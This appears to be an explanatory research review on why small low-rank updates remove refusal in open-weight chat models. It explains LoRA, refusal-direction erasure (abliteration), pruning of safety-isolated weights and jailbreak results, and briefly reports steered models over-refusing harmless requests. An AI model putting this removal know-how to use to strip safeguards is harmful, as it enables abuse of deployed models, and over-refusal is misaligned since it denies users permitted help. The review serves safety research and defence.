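# Why small low-rank weight updates suffice to remove safety behavior

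## Refusal, weight updates and what rank means

A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained to hold a conversation and carry out requests. Part of that training, called safety training, teaches the model to refuse requests the developer considers harmful, such as writing a phishing email. A model trained this way is called an aligned model.

Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Others keep the weights private but let customers adjust a copy through a paid service. Outsiders can train both kinds of model further, and since 2023 researchers have repeatedly found that doing so can remove most of a model's refusals while leaving it about as good at ordinary work. A small add-on of trained numbers is enough, often well under one percent of the model's size. Researchers still disagree about why such a small change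 has so large an effect, and the answer depends on what "small" means here and how they count refusals.

### Where refusal comes from

Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first train a network that starts with random weights to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this stage pretraining and its product a base model, which is generally not yet suited to practical use. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant and includes safety training.

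The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few organizations that publish what goes into post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (trained numbers, most of them weights). Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, training the base took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors (GPUs), and post-training took about 9 days. Post-training had three steps. In the supervised step, the model learned to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learned from pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and a checker scored them.

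Safety prompts make up about 4 percent of the 2.3 million supervised examples and about 6 percent of the 200,000 preference pairs, based on adding up the prompts in each list. The list of reinforcement-learning prompts has no safety category.

At least in this model family, refusal is learned late in training and from a small share of the examples. That may partly explain why few examples are enough to remove it, but the share of examples is a poor guide to how far training moved the weights, and it doesn't show where in the model they changed.

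Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. Most work on refusal instead restricts how the weights can change, in a way that takes a little linear algebra to describe.

### Weights, activations and directions

Nearly all of a model's weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix W turns an input vector x, which is a list of numbers, into another list, the output Wx. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the input, with the entries of W as the weights. Training adjusts these entries a little at a time to improve the model's outputs.

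Current language models are mostly transformers, a design in which the model gives each token a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes it up through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total for each token the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. They analyze only toy models in detail, with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the addition is part of the architecture, so it also happens in large models. Real layers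 also rescale the vector and apply nonlinear steps, so the equation above is schematic.

An activation is the vector that a model holds for a token at a given layer. The architecture gives no reason to expect individual numbers in that vector to have their own meanings, such as the 17th entry representing politeness. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of activations, rotate every matrix that acts on it to match, and get a model with identical behavior but entirely different entries. A direction, meaning a line in the space along which some property varies, survives this rotation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly defines a linear feature by a direction in the residual stream.

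Suppose activations on French text lie further along a certain direction than activations on English text. A later layer can then measure how French the text is with a single dot product, which multiplies the activation by the direction entry by entry and adds up the results. A model could represent the harmfulness of a request in the same way, and some researchers argue that one such direction controls whether a model refuses.

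A few directions and all their combinations form a subspace, and the stream has room for many subspaces. Elhage and colleagues note that an attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention layer, often works in a subspace of just 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. They also note that what a layer adds stays in the stream until another layer removes it, so a small change that an early layer makes along one direction is available to every later layer.

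### What rank counts

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. For example, multiplying each entry of b = (3, 1, 0) by every entry of a = (1, 0, 2) gives a rank-one matrix with rows (3, 0, 6), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). The six numbers in a and b determine all nine entries. The input (1, 5, 1) has a dot product of 3 with a, so the output is three times b, or (9, 3, 0). The input (2, 7, −1) has a dot product of 0 with a, so the output is zero.

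The output is always a multiple of b, and that multiple depends only on the input's component along a. A matrix of this kind has rank one. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r rank-one matrices and cannot be written as a sum of fewer. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have any rank up to 4,096.

Rank counts every direction in which a matrix acts, however weakly, so it describes trained matrices poorly, because noise in training adds a small component in nearly every direction. Papers therefore often report the stable rank. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs along its various directions. Stable rank is the sum of their squares (the squared Frobenius norm, which also equals the sum of the squares of all the entries) divided by the square of the largest. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4, but its stable rank is 103/100, or 1.03, because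 it acts mostly in one direction.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, builds the restriction into the training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the original matrix W and learn only a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with r much smaller than d or k. The correction BA is the same size as W, but its rank is at most r. *BaLoRA* (2026) calls A the reduction matrix and B the reconstruction matrix. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B builds a full-length correction from them. When r = 1, this is the toy case again, with the row a as A and the column b as B. B starts at zero, so the correction has no effect until training begins. The adapter is the set of trained A and B matrices for all the weight matrices being corrected.

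A square matrix with 4,096 rows, a common size in models with seven or eight billion parameters, has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. A correction of rank r needs 4,096 × r numbers for A and the same for B, or 8,192 × r in total, which is far fewer when r is small.

| Rank | Trained numbers | Share of the full matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8,192 | about 0.05% |
| 8 | 65,536 | about 0.4% |
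| 64 | 524,288 | about 3% |
| 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

A low-rank update can change all 16.8 million entries of W, because BA generally has nonzero values throughout, but the entries can only change in a tightly coordinated way. The rank also doesn't determine how large the change is. Hu and colleagues measured a rank-4 update to an attention matrix in GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. The update's Frobenius norm was 6.91, about 11 percent of the matrix's own norm of 61.95.

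The rank also describes each matrix separately, and an adapter usually changes many matrices. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers and uses vectors with 12,288 entries. A rank-one adapter that changes two attention matrices in every layer changes 192 matrices and has 2 × 192 × 12,288, or about 4.7 million, trained numbers. It reads from 192 directions and writes to 192 directions, with nonlinear steps in between, so its effect on the whole model can be much more complex than "rank one" suggests.

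Even so, 4.7 million parameters is under 0.003 percent of GPT-3. At rank 4, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customized versions need about 354 gigabytes because they share one copy of the original, whereas a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. The operator can merge an adapter into the weights, in which case the model runs exactly as fast as before, or keep it separate and swap it for another on demand. Swapping adapters would make it practical to give each user one trained on their own data and loaded only for them.

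### Counting refusals, and miscounting them

Researchers measure refusal by giving a model a fixed list of harmful requests and sorting its responses into answers and refusals. This sorting is prone to error. The share of requests that the model answers is its harmful compliance, which many papers call attack success rate.

The cheapest way to detect refusals is to search for stock phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a typical keyword judge, which counts an answer as compliance if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, is at least ten characters long and is not an error message or a block from the provider. This costs nothing, which matters when there are about 215,000 answers to sort. But these rules count an answer that apologizes and then helps as a refusal, and they count unusually worded refusals and lines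 of gibberish as compliance.

The usual alternative is to use a second language model as a judge. Meta's Llama Guard labels an exchange safe or unsafe, while other judges check whether the answer fulfills the request. These judges also make mistakes. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that when the experimenters altered a Llama model's internal activations so strongly that it produced nonsense, Llama Guard often flagged the nonsense as unsafe. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, with a prompt designed to screen out irrelevant output, did better.

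*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) had already found that existing automated judges rated attacks as far more effective than human graders did, partly because attacks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable. The StrongREJECT judge therefore scores both the model's willingness to answer and the quality of its answer.

Fine-tuning makes the problem worse because it can break a model's ability to write. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four small Llama and Qwen chat models on harmless data, then tested the resulting models on 1,840 unsafe requests. One of the data sets, ARC, consists of multiple-choice science questions whose correct output is a single letter. Some of the models trained on it also replied with a single letter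 when asked for help with a crime.

A single letter can't help anyone commit a crime, but Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. After ARC training, the rate of answers it labelled harmful rose from 27 to 49 percent for the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and from 7 to 36 percent for the one with 8 billion. When the 4-billion-parameter model was instead trained on mathematics problems with written-out solutions, its rate fell from 27 to 8 percent. ARC training had mostly removed the model's ability to answer in sentences, but the ARC figures alone would suggest that training on science questions had removed its safety training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard's labels mean little here because these exchanges are too different from its training data.

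They recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. Perplexity measures how poorly a reference language model predicts a text, so incoherent text scores high. In their data, the harm rate rose with perplexity.

Safety is hard to measure even when a model's answers are coherent. After training on general instructions, the models' compliance rates were mostly higher than their harmfulness rates, because a model can engage with a bad request and still say nothing dangerous. For the smallest model, the two measures could move in opposite directions. Measured safety also depends on the choice of questions. After the mathematics training, one Llama model looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

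The other common precaution is to check utility, the model's performance on ordinary tasks, and to disregard any loss of refusal that comes with a collapse in ability. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the fine-tuning run that gave Qwen3-8B the highest harmfulness score, with no other condition. The resulting model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, had dropped from 59 percent to 18. Their main results therefore include only runs in which the model lost at most a tenth of its exam score. This check is incomplete, though, because a model that answers everything with a letter could pass a multiple-choice exam.

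### The result that needs explaining

The question became pressing in 2023, when Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish published *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They trained adapters for the Llama 2-Chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using one GPU and spending less than 200 dollars. Meta had put a great deal of work into the safety of these models, including extensive red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad output.

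Of the 783 harmful requests in their own set, the original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 (95 percent) and the altered model refused 5 (0.6 percent). The altered model also refused 5 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests. The model's score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference. The smaller models and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, also lost nearly all their refusals. Mixtral's scores on MMLU and HellaSwag each dropped by less than one point.

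The adapter also reduced refusals outside the topics it was trained on, so it did not work topic by topic. Lermen and colleagues later added 103 requests about copyright, which their training data did not cover, and the refusal rate over the whole enlarged set was still only 1.9 percent.

The refusal counts are quite trustworthy, despite the pitfalls of counting. Lermen and colleagues searched for stock phrases, had a human read all 886 answers from the 70-billion-parameter model, and reported the higher count. But the reader looked for refusals and did not grade how useful the answers were, and both utility tests are multiple-choice. The study therefore leaves some room to suspect that the altered model complied more often than it gave useful answers.

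Later work closes most of that gap and shows that newer models hold up no better. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, including five with special defenses against tampering. They graded answers with StrongREJECT, which gives a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how specific and convincing an answer is. With the limit on lost exam scores in force, all 21 models reached at least 0.74 under the most effective of nine kinds of tampering. Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA alone averaged 0.81, nearly as high as full fine-tuning. Some of the models had weaker safety behavior to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before any tampering.

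Larger models were not more resistant either. In a smaller set of runs, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 after LoRA and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, both higher than their 8-billion-parameter relatives. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same pattern in other families. In its tests, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters complied with 72 to 79 percent of harmful requests after LoRA fine-tuning.

Results for benign fine-tuning, which uses data with nothing harmful in them, are less settled. Hossain and colleagues found that it also raises harmfulness, but much less than malicious fine-tuning does. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average harmfulness was 0.35 after benign fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues often found no lasting rise. The two teams selected runs for different purposes: Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful of 40 runs for each model and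 method, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues kept the run that did best at its task.

All of these are open-weight models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. For open models up to that size, the result is among the best established in the field. The experiments are indirect evidence about the leading closed models, which are stronger and which outsiders can fine-tune, if at all, only through a service the developer controls.

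Researchers have proposed four main explanations, which may overlap. One is that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, so an update that can detect and write to one direction is enough to cancel it. Another is that safety depends on a small set of weights, which an update can damage without harming general ability. A third is that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that gets past them continues much as the base model would have. The fourth is that most behavior changes that fine-tuning can produce, including the loss of refusal, need only a low-rank update.

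## The view that refusal runs through a single direction

The single-direction explanation is the most specific of the four because it identifies one thing inside the model that an update would have to change. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues argued for it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). According to their preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), they first looked for a circuit, meaning the particular attention heads and neurons that together produce a refusal, but found only its rough outline. So they began studying what the model's activations represent instead.

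The hypothesis was that harmful requests as different as those for a phishing email and a bomb recipe all produce the same feature partway through the layers, and that the model refuses whenever this feature is present. If so, removing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

### Finding a candidate

Researchers find the feature with a method called difference in means. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations within each set, and subtract one average from the other.

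Suppose activations had only three entries, averaging (5, 6, 1) on harmful requests and (2, 2, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third entry is zero because it has the same average in both sets. In a real model, averaging over enough requests and subtracting should likewise cancel most differences between individual requests, such as topic, length and wording, and leave the systematic differences between the two sets.

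The method doesn't identify what that difference represents. It could be harmfulness, danger, an intention to refuse, or some quirk of how people write lists of harmful requests. Every layer has its own difference in means, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests. The name "refusal direction" therefore describes what the direction does to behavior, and they make no claim in the preview post about what it represents.

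*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) later found a similar direction by a different method, comparing each base model with its aligned version. Alignment shifts the activations on all requests, so the analysis subtracts the shift that harmful and harmless requests share and takes the main direction of what is left. The cosine between that direction and the refusal direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B, and only 0.50 in Qwen2.5 7B. In the Llama and Gemma models, then, the refusal direction is close to the main change that alignment made specifically for harmful requests.

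### The two tests

Erasing a direction means subtracting an activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

In the toy example, the harmful average (5, 6, 1) has a component of 7.8 along r, and the harmless average (2, 2, 1) has a component of 2.8. Subtracting these components leaves (0.32, −0.24, 1) in both cases. The averages always coincide after this step because they differ only along r. Individual requests can still differ in other directions. Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer and every token so that later layers could not restore it.

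In the other test, they added the direction to activations on harmless requests, at a single layer and in the amount typical of harmful requests. In the toy example, this adds (3, 4, 0) to (2, 2, 1), which gives (5, 6, 1), the average for harmful requests.

They ran both tests on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The test set had 100 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, in categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. They scored the answers to harmful requests with a list of refusal phrases and, separately, with Llama Guard. Both methods have the weaknesses described earlier, but they tend to fail on different answers, so scoring errors are less likely to explain the result.

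Both predictions held in all 13 models. Arditi and colleagues report that erasing the direction in Llama 3 8B lowered its refusal score on harmful requests from 0.95 to 0.01. Lermen and colleagues got about the same drop in Llama 2 by training an adapter. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for five books on machine learning, Gemma 7B refused, saying that this would be unethical and that machine learning can be used for malicious purposes.

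The erasure result is more informative than the second result. Arditi and colleagues call the second unsurprising, since earlier work had already raised refusal rates by adding a harmfulness direction, though only by 8 percentage points in the one case they cite. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later commented on the preview post that he had considered it standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions. The erasure result was harder to predict because an earlier team had extracted a refusal direction and used it to change multiple-choice answers, but couldn't stop the model from refusing in ordinary text.

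Erasing a direction does more than probing to separate cause from correlation. Harmful and harmless requests differ in vocabulary and subject, so a probe could find many directions that distinguish them. Erasing a direction that only tracks vocabulary should leave refusal unchanged.

Later experiments extend the finding. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* tested 14 languages and found that a direction taken from English requests carries over to the others. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in effect repeated the addition test on five models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Adding the direction to the models' activations raised refusals of harmless requests by 94 percentage points on average.

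### Why a rank-one change is enough

The erasure described so far acts on activations while the model runs. Changing only the weights can produce the same effect, and linear algebra gives the rank of that change.

Because the residual stream is a running sum, it has no component along r if none of its terms has one. It is therefore enough to alter each matrix that writes to the stream so that it never writes along r. Removing the component along r from a matrix's output Wx gives

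Wx − r(rᵀWx)

where rᵀ is r laid out as a row, so that rᵀ times a vector is the dot product. Both terms end in x, so a single new matrix produces this output directly:

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

Because r is a column and rᵀW is a row, the change has rank one, whatever the size or rank of W.

In a toy example where W has three rows and the direction r is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the row rᵀW is 0.6 times the first row of W plus 0.8 times the second, which comes to (3, 4, 10).

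| Row | W | r(rᵀW) | W′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5, 0, 10 | 1.8, 2.4, 6 | 3.2, −2.4, 4 |
| 2 | 0, 5, 5 | 2.4, 3.2, 8 | −2.4, 1.8, −3 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 3 |

Each row of the change is a multiple of (3, 4, 10). For the input (1, 1, 1), W outputs (15, 10, 6), which has a component of 17 along r, while W′ outputs (4.8, −3.6, 6), which has no component along r. For the input (4, −3, 0), both matrices output (20, −15, 5), because W's output already had no component along r. The edit removes only the output's component along r, which is some reason to expect a model's other abilities to survive it.

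In LoRA notation, the edit is W′ = W + BA, with B = −r and A = rᵀW. A rank-one adapter on each edited matrix could therefore hold the edit exactly, but it would store more numbers than the edit needs, because the column r is the same for every matrix and the row rᵀW can be computed from r and the existing weights. In a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, the 4,096 numbers in r determine the change to the whole model.

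The edit is small in size as well as in rank. If a matrix with 4,096 rows writes about equally strongly in every direction, removing one direction changes it by 1/√4,096 of its Frobenius norm, or about 1.6 percent. The rank-4 update that Hu and colleagues measured in GPT-3 was 11 percent of the original matrix's norm.

In its strongest form, the single-direction view holds that refusal of every kind of harmful request depends on the same direction. This would explain both why a small update is enough to remove refusal and why the effect spreads to topics outside the training data. Lermen and colleagues' adapter, for example, reduced refusals on copyright requests, a topic missing from its training data. That result would be surprising if refusal used a separate mechanism for each topic, but an update that blocked a shared direction for some topics would also block it for the rest.

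The edit's simplicity also led to wide use. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, Nanda counted about 5,000 models whose names indicate a variant of the technique. He had expected little demand because fine-tuning could already remove refusal cheaply, but concluded that he had been wrong.

### Where the erasure fell short, and what it cost

The result looks less uniform on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on it with and without their default system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6 percent of the requests when it had its system prompt and 79.9 percent when it did not. The prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B, which complied with 79.2 percent when it had the prompt and 74.8 percent when it did not.

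Llama 2's default prompt includes lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's just describes the model as a helpful assistant. A likely explanation is that the edited Llama still follows its prompt's instructions to decline such requests, which gives it a second way to refuse that erasing the direction doesn't block. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two models also differ in their training. But it does show that a model without the refusal direction can still turn down most harmful requests when its input includes instructions to do so.

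Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on general-knowledge and reasoning exams. The clearest loss was in Qwen 7B, which dropped 6.3 points on GSM8K, a test of school math problems that require written solutions.

Scores also fell on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues point out that these questions touch on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics of safety training. If they are right, scores fell more because the model became less cautious than because it lost knowledge. Either way, the edit changed answers to questions that weren't requests for harmful help.

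Standard tests can miss other side effects entirely. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) erased the refusal direction in several models and then tested how well they judged whether actions were right or wrong. OLMo 3 7B's accuracy barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.73. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.60, whereas erasing random directions left it at about 0.75. The refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B apparently carries something the model also uses for moral judgment.

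Arditi and colleagues warned that their finding might not hold for future models, and results so far are mixed. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared an older and a newer release in five pairs of open models. After direction-based removal, the newer release kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one across the pairs. The larger gaps may be due to better safety training, but they may also be due to architecture. Young notes that some architectures rescale a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which lets part of an erased direction back in.

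### Strengthening refusal with the same algebra

If a rank-one change can weaken refusal by removing a direction, a rank-one change of the opposite sign should strengthen it. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, tested this with a method they call Rank-One Safety Injection, or ROSI. It finds the direction by difference in means and then adds a column times a row to each matrix that writes to the residual stream:

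W′ = W + α r w̄ᵀ

The column r is the refusal direction again, and α is a small number that sets the strength. The row w̄ᵀ is the average of the rows of W.

They applied the change to nine aligned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on 550 harmful requests, with Llama Guard as the judge. Most of the models already refused more than 95 percent of the requests, so they had little room to improve. Among the weaker models, refusals rose from 81.3 to 99.5 percent for Yi 6B and from 79.5 to 92.7 percent for Llama 3.2 1B. The effect was often larger on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. On one jailbreak set, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 90.7 percent of the harmful prompts before the change and 36.7 percent after it.

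The models kept their ordinary abilities about as well as they had under erasure, and no model's MMLU score moved by more than 0.6 points. But the smallest models became overcautious. Qwen2.5 0.5B's rate of compliance with harmless requests, for example, fell from 98.6 to 91.4 percent.

ROSI isn't quite the reverse of erasure, because its row is the average of W's rows where erasure uses rᵀW. The exact reverse is

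W′ = W + α r(rᵀW)

which amplifies whatever the matrix already writes along r. In the toy example, the input (4, −3, 0) produces no output along r, so the exact reverse adds nothing for that input. The average row of the toy matrix is (7/3, 2, 6), and its dot product with (4, −3, 0) is about 3.3, so ROSI pushes the output toward refusal by 3.3 times α even though there was no refusal signal to amplify.

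Chhabra and colleagues used the exact form on a Llama 2 7B model that others had fine-tuned on medical text. They took the refusal direction from the original aligned model and applied the change in a single layer. This cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack from 31 percent to 4 percent. Using the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction cut it only to 25 percent.

Their full method adds a further restriction, so that the change acts mainly on outputs typical of harmful requests. Across five fine-tuned models, it raised refusals of harmless requests by an average of 0.2 points, compared with 7.5 points for ROSI. That fits the toy calculation, although the two methods also differ in other ways, such as how many layers they edit. The gains in safety were uneven. The repair reduced compliance with harmful finance requests from 72 to 7 percent in a Gemma 2 model fine-tuned for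 finance, but only from 8.5 to 7.1 percent in the corresponding Llama 2 model.

Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried ROSI on four Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned not to refuse. To get a usable direction from these models, they added a system prompt telling the models to reject harmful requests. With that direction, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version went from 65.8 percent safe answers to 100 percent, and it kept this behavior after they removed the prompt. When they looked for the direction without the prompt, that model still improved, to 88.9 percent, but the other three gave fewer safe answers than they had originally. Evidently, these models could still represent a reason to refuse after being fine-tuned against refusal, at least when a prompt gave them one.

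These results strengthen the causal claim. Pushing along one direction raises refusal, removing it lowers refusal, and both kinds of change have rank one.

### How much of refusal the direction explains

Changing a single direction is enough to change whether a model refuses, but this does not show that the direction is all there is to refusal. In their preview post, Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how a model computes the direction from the text of a harmful request, or how the direction then leads to the words of a refusal.

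They also left open what the direction represents, and there are signs that it mixes a judgment about harm with a decision to refuse. The reason given in Gemma's steered answer about machine-learning books was harm. Arditi and colleagues found that the direction already separates harmful from harmless requests in base models, before any safety training. But Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction in the base version of OLMo 3 and found that its cosine similarity with the aligned model's was only 0.155. Both findings make sense if a base model can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones and post-training builds most of the link between that distinction and refusal.

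Reblitz-Richardson argues that how easily refusal can be removed does not show what information the model uses when it refuses. In OLMo 3, erasing one direction reduced the refusal rate to zero, though it started at only 0.25. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, no single direction removed refusal while keeping the answers coherent. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, though steering along any of them had much the same effect.

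The algebra proves that a rank-one edit exists that removes most refusals, but ordinary fine-tuning need not find it, and a typical adapter could not reproduce it exactly. Many adapters, for instance, change only attention matrices, while the edit changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including those in the MLPs. Such an adapter would have to weaken the refusal signal in some other way.

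There is less direct evidence on how fine-tuning changes the direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that it drifted in all three models studied as they were trained on general dialogue and reasoning problems, with the most drift early in training. This drift may contribute to the loss of safety, but the paper offers that only as a guess.

Chhabra and colleagues found that, at the layer they studied in the medical Llama 2 model, the amount written along the refusal direction on harmful requests was about a quarter lower than in the original aligned model. This loss came almost entirely from earlier layers changing the layer's inputs, rather than from changes to its own output weights. The harmful and harmless requests had also moved closer together along every direction they checked, so the change wasn't specific to one direction. The weakening was partial, unlike the complete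 removal by the rank-one edit, and the model still refused all 100 direct harmful requests in their basic test.

The position in the text also matters. Cao, Lyu and colleagues found in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) that the harmfulness signal weakens just before the answer begins, where researchers usually measure the refusal direction, but stays intact at the end of the request.

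One direction in the activations can also depend on weights in many places. In OLMo 3, Reblitz-Richardson traced which attention heads write the refusal signal. The top ten accounted for 45 percent of the heads' specific contribution, and the top 67 for 80 percent. The MLPs also supplied a large share of the signal that reaches the point that determines whether the model refuses. Fine-tuning could therefore weaken the signal through small changes to many different weights, none of them resembling the rank-one edit.

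## The view that safety rests on a small, separable set of weights

The single-direction account works back from activations to weights, but Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined the weights directly in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They looked for the smallest set of weights that contributes to refusal and to nothing else. If that set is tiny, an update could remove refusal by damaging only those weights, and the rest of the model would keep working.

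It is hard to isolate weights that matter for safety and nothing else. In the paper's example, a user requests five steps to commit fraud. To refuse, a model has to parse the request for a list of steps, identify fraud as illegal, and write a grammatical reply. Weights that help with any of this matter for refusal, but many of them also matter for ordinary tasks.

### Isolating the weights that matter only for refusal

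The method borrows from pruning, the practice of deleting a network's least useful weights to make it smaller. Each weight gets a score for its importance to a set of example answers:

score = | weight × gradient of the loss |

The loss measures how improbable an example answer is under the model, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a weight changes. The product of the weight and its gradient estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. For instance, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.04 scores 0.02.

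Wei and colleagues scored the weights twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions. They took the weights with the highest scores on refusals and dropped any that also scored high on ordinary instructions. For example, they would drop a weight that scored 0.02 on refusals and 0.03 on ordinary instructions, but keep one that scored 0.02 and 0.001.

They use "neuron" to mean one of these weights, a single entry of a weight matrix. This can be confusing because in most other work a neuron is a unit inside an MLP, with thousands of weights leading into and out of it.

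They also ran the analysis by rank. For each matrix, they recorded the outputs during refusals and found the directions along which those outputs are largest. If u is a unit vector along one of these directions, the part of the matrix that writes along it is u(uᵀW). This is the same expression as in the refusal-direction edit, and each rank-one piece counts as one "rank". They then found the leading directions for ordinary answers and removed only the part of the safety pieces that doesn't write along them.

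In the toy matrix from the refusal-direction edit, removing everything along (0.6, 0.8, 0) changed the first two rows. If ordinary answers depend mainly on the first entry of the output, the isolated removal changes only the second row, by subtracting (2.4, 3.2, 8). This change still has rank one, and it leaves the matrix's contribution to the first entry exactly as it was.

### What the removals did to Llama 2

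Wei and colleagues experimented on the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They measured harmful compliance on 100 AdvBench requests by searching the responses for stock refusal phrases, and measured utility as average accuracy on six question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Model | Removed | Harmful compliance, ordinary prompting | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | Nothing | 0% | 0.58 |
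| 7B | 2.4% of weights, isolated | 92% | 0.51 |
| 7B | 6 of 4,096 ranks, isolated | 71% | 0.58 |
| 13B | 1.7% of weights, isolated | 96% | 0.54 |
| 13B | Up to 120 of 5,120 ranks, isolated | 30–41% | 0.60–0.62 |
| 13B | Up to 120 of 5,120 ranks, isolated, less utility protected | 91% | 0.52 |

Jailbreaks worked after even smaller removals. The original 13-billion-parameter model resisted every tested adversarial suffix (a string of characters added to a prompt to get around refusal). With 0.5 percent of its weights removed, it complied with 13 percent of plain harmful requests and 84 percent of those with a suffix.

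Random guessing would score about 0.375 across the six accuracy tests, since three offer two options and the other three generally offer four. The 7-billion-parameter model therefore lost about a third of its margin over guessing when its accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Because damaged models also stop producing refusal phrases, some of the 92 percent may not be useful compliance. Removing six ranks is more convincing because accuracy didn't fall at all, although multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's writing. The rank result is clearly weaker in the larger model, where high compliance came only with a large drop in accuracy.

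The result depended on isolating the safety ranks. When Wei and colleagues removed the single most important safety rank from each matrix without isolating it, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 0.38, no better than guessing. The largest component of a matrix's output during a refusal is evidently necessary for generating nearly any text. Erasing the refusal direction didn't have this effect, probably because difference in means already provides a kind of isolation by subtracting the average for harmless requests, which cancels whatever harmful and harmless requests share.

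Wei and colleagues found less overlap between safety and utility weights in the MLP layers than in the attention layers. They took the top 5 percent of weights for each purpose and compared the two sets matrix by matrix; the sets shared fewer weights in the MLP matrices. The leading directions for refusals and ordinary answers were also less alike in those matrices.

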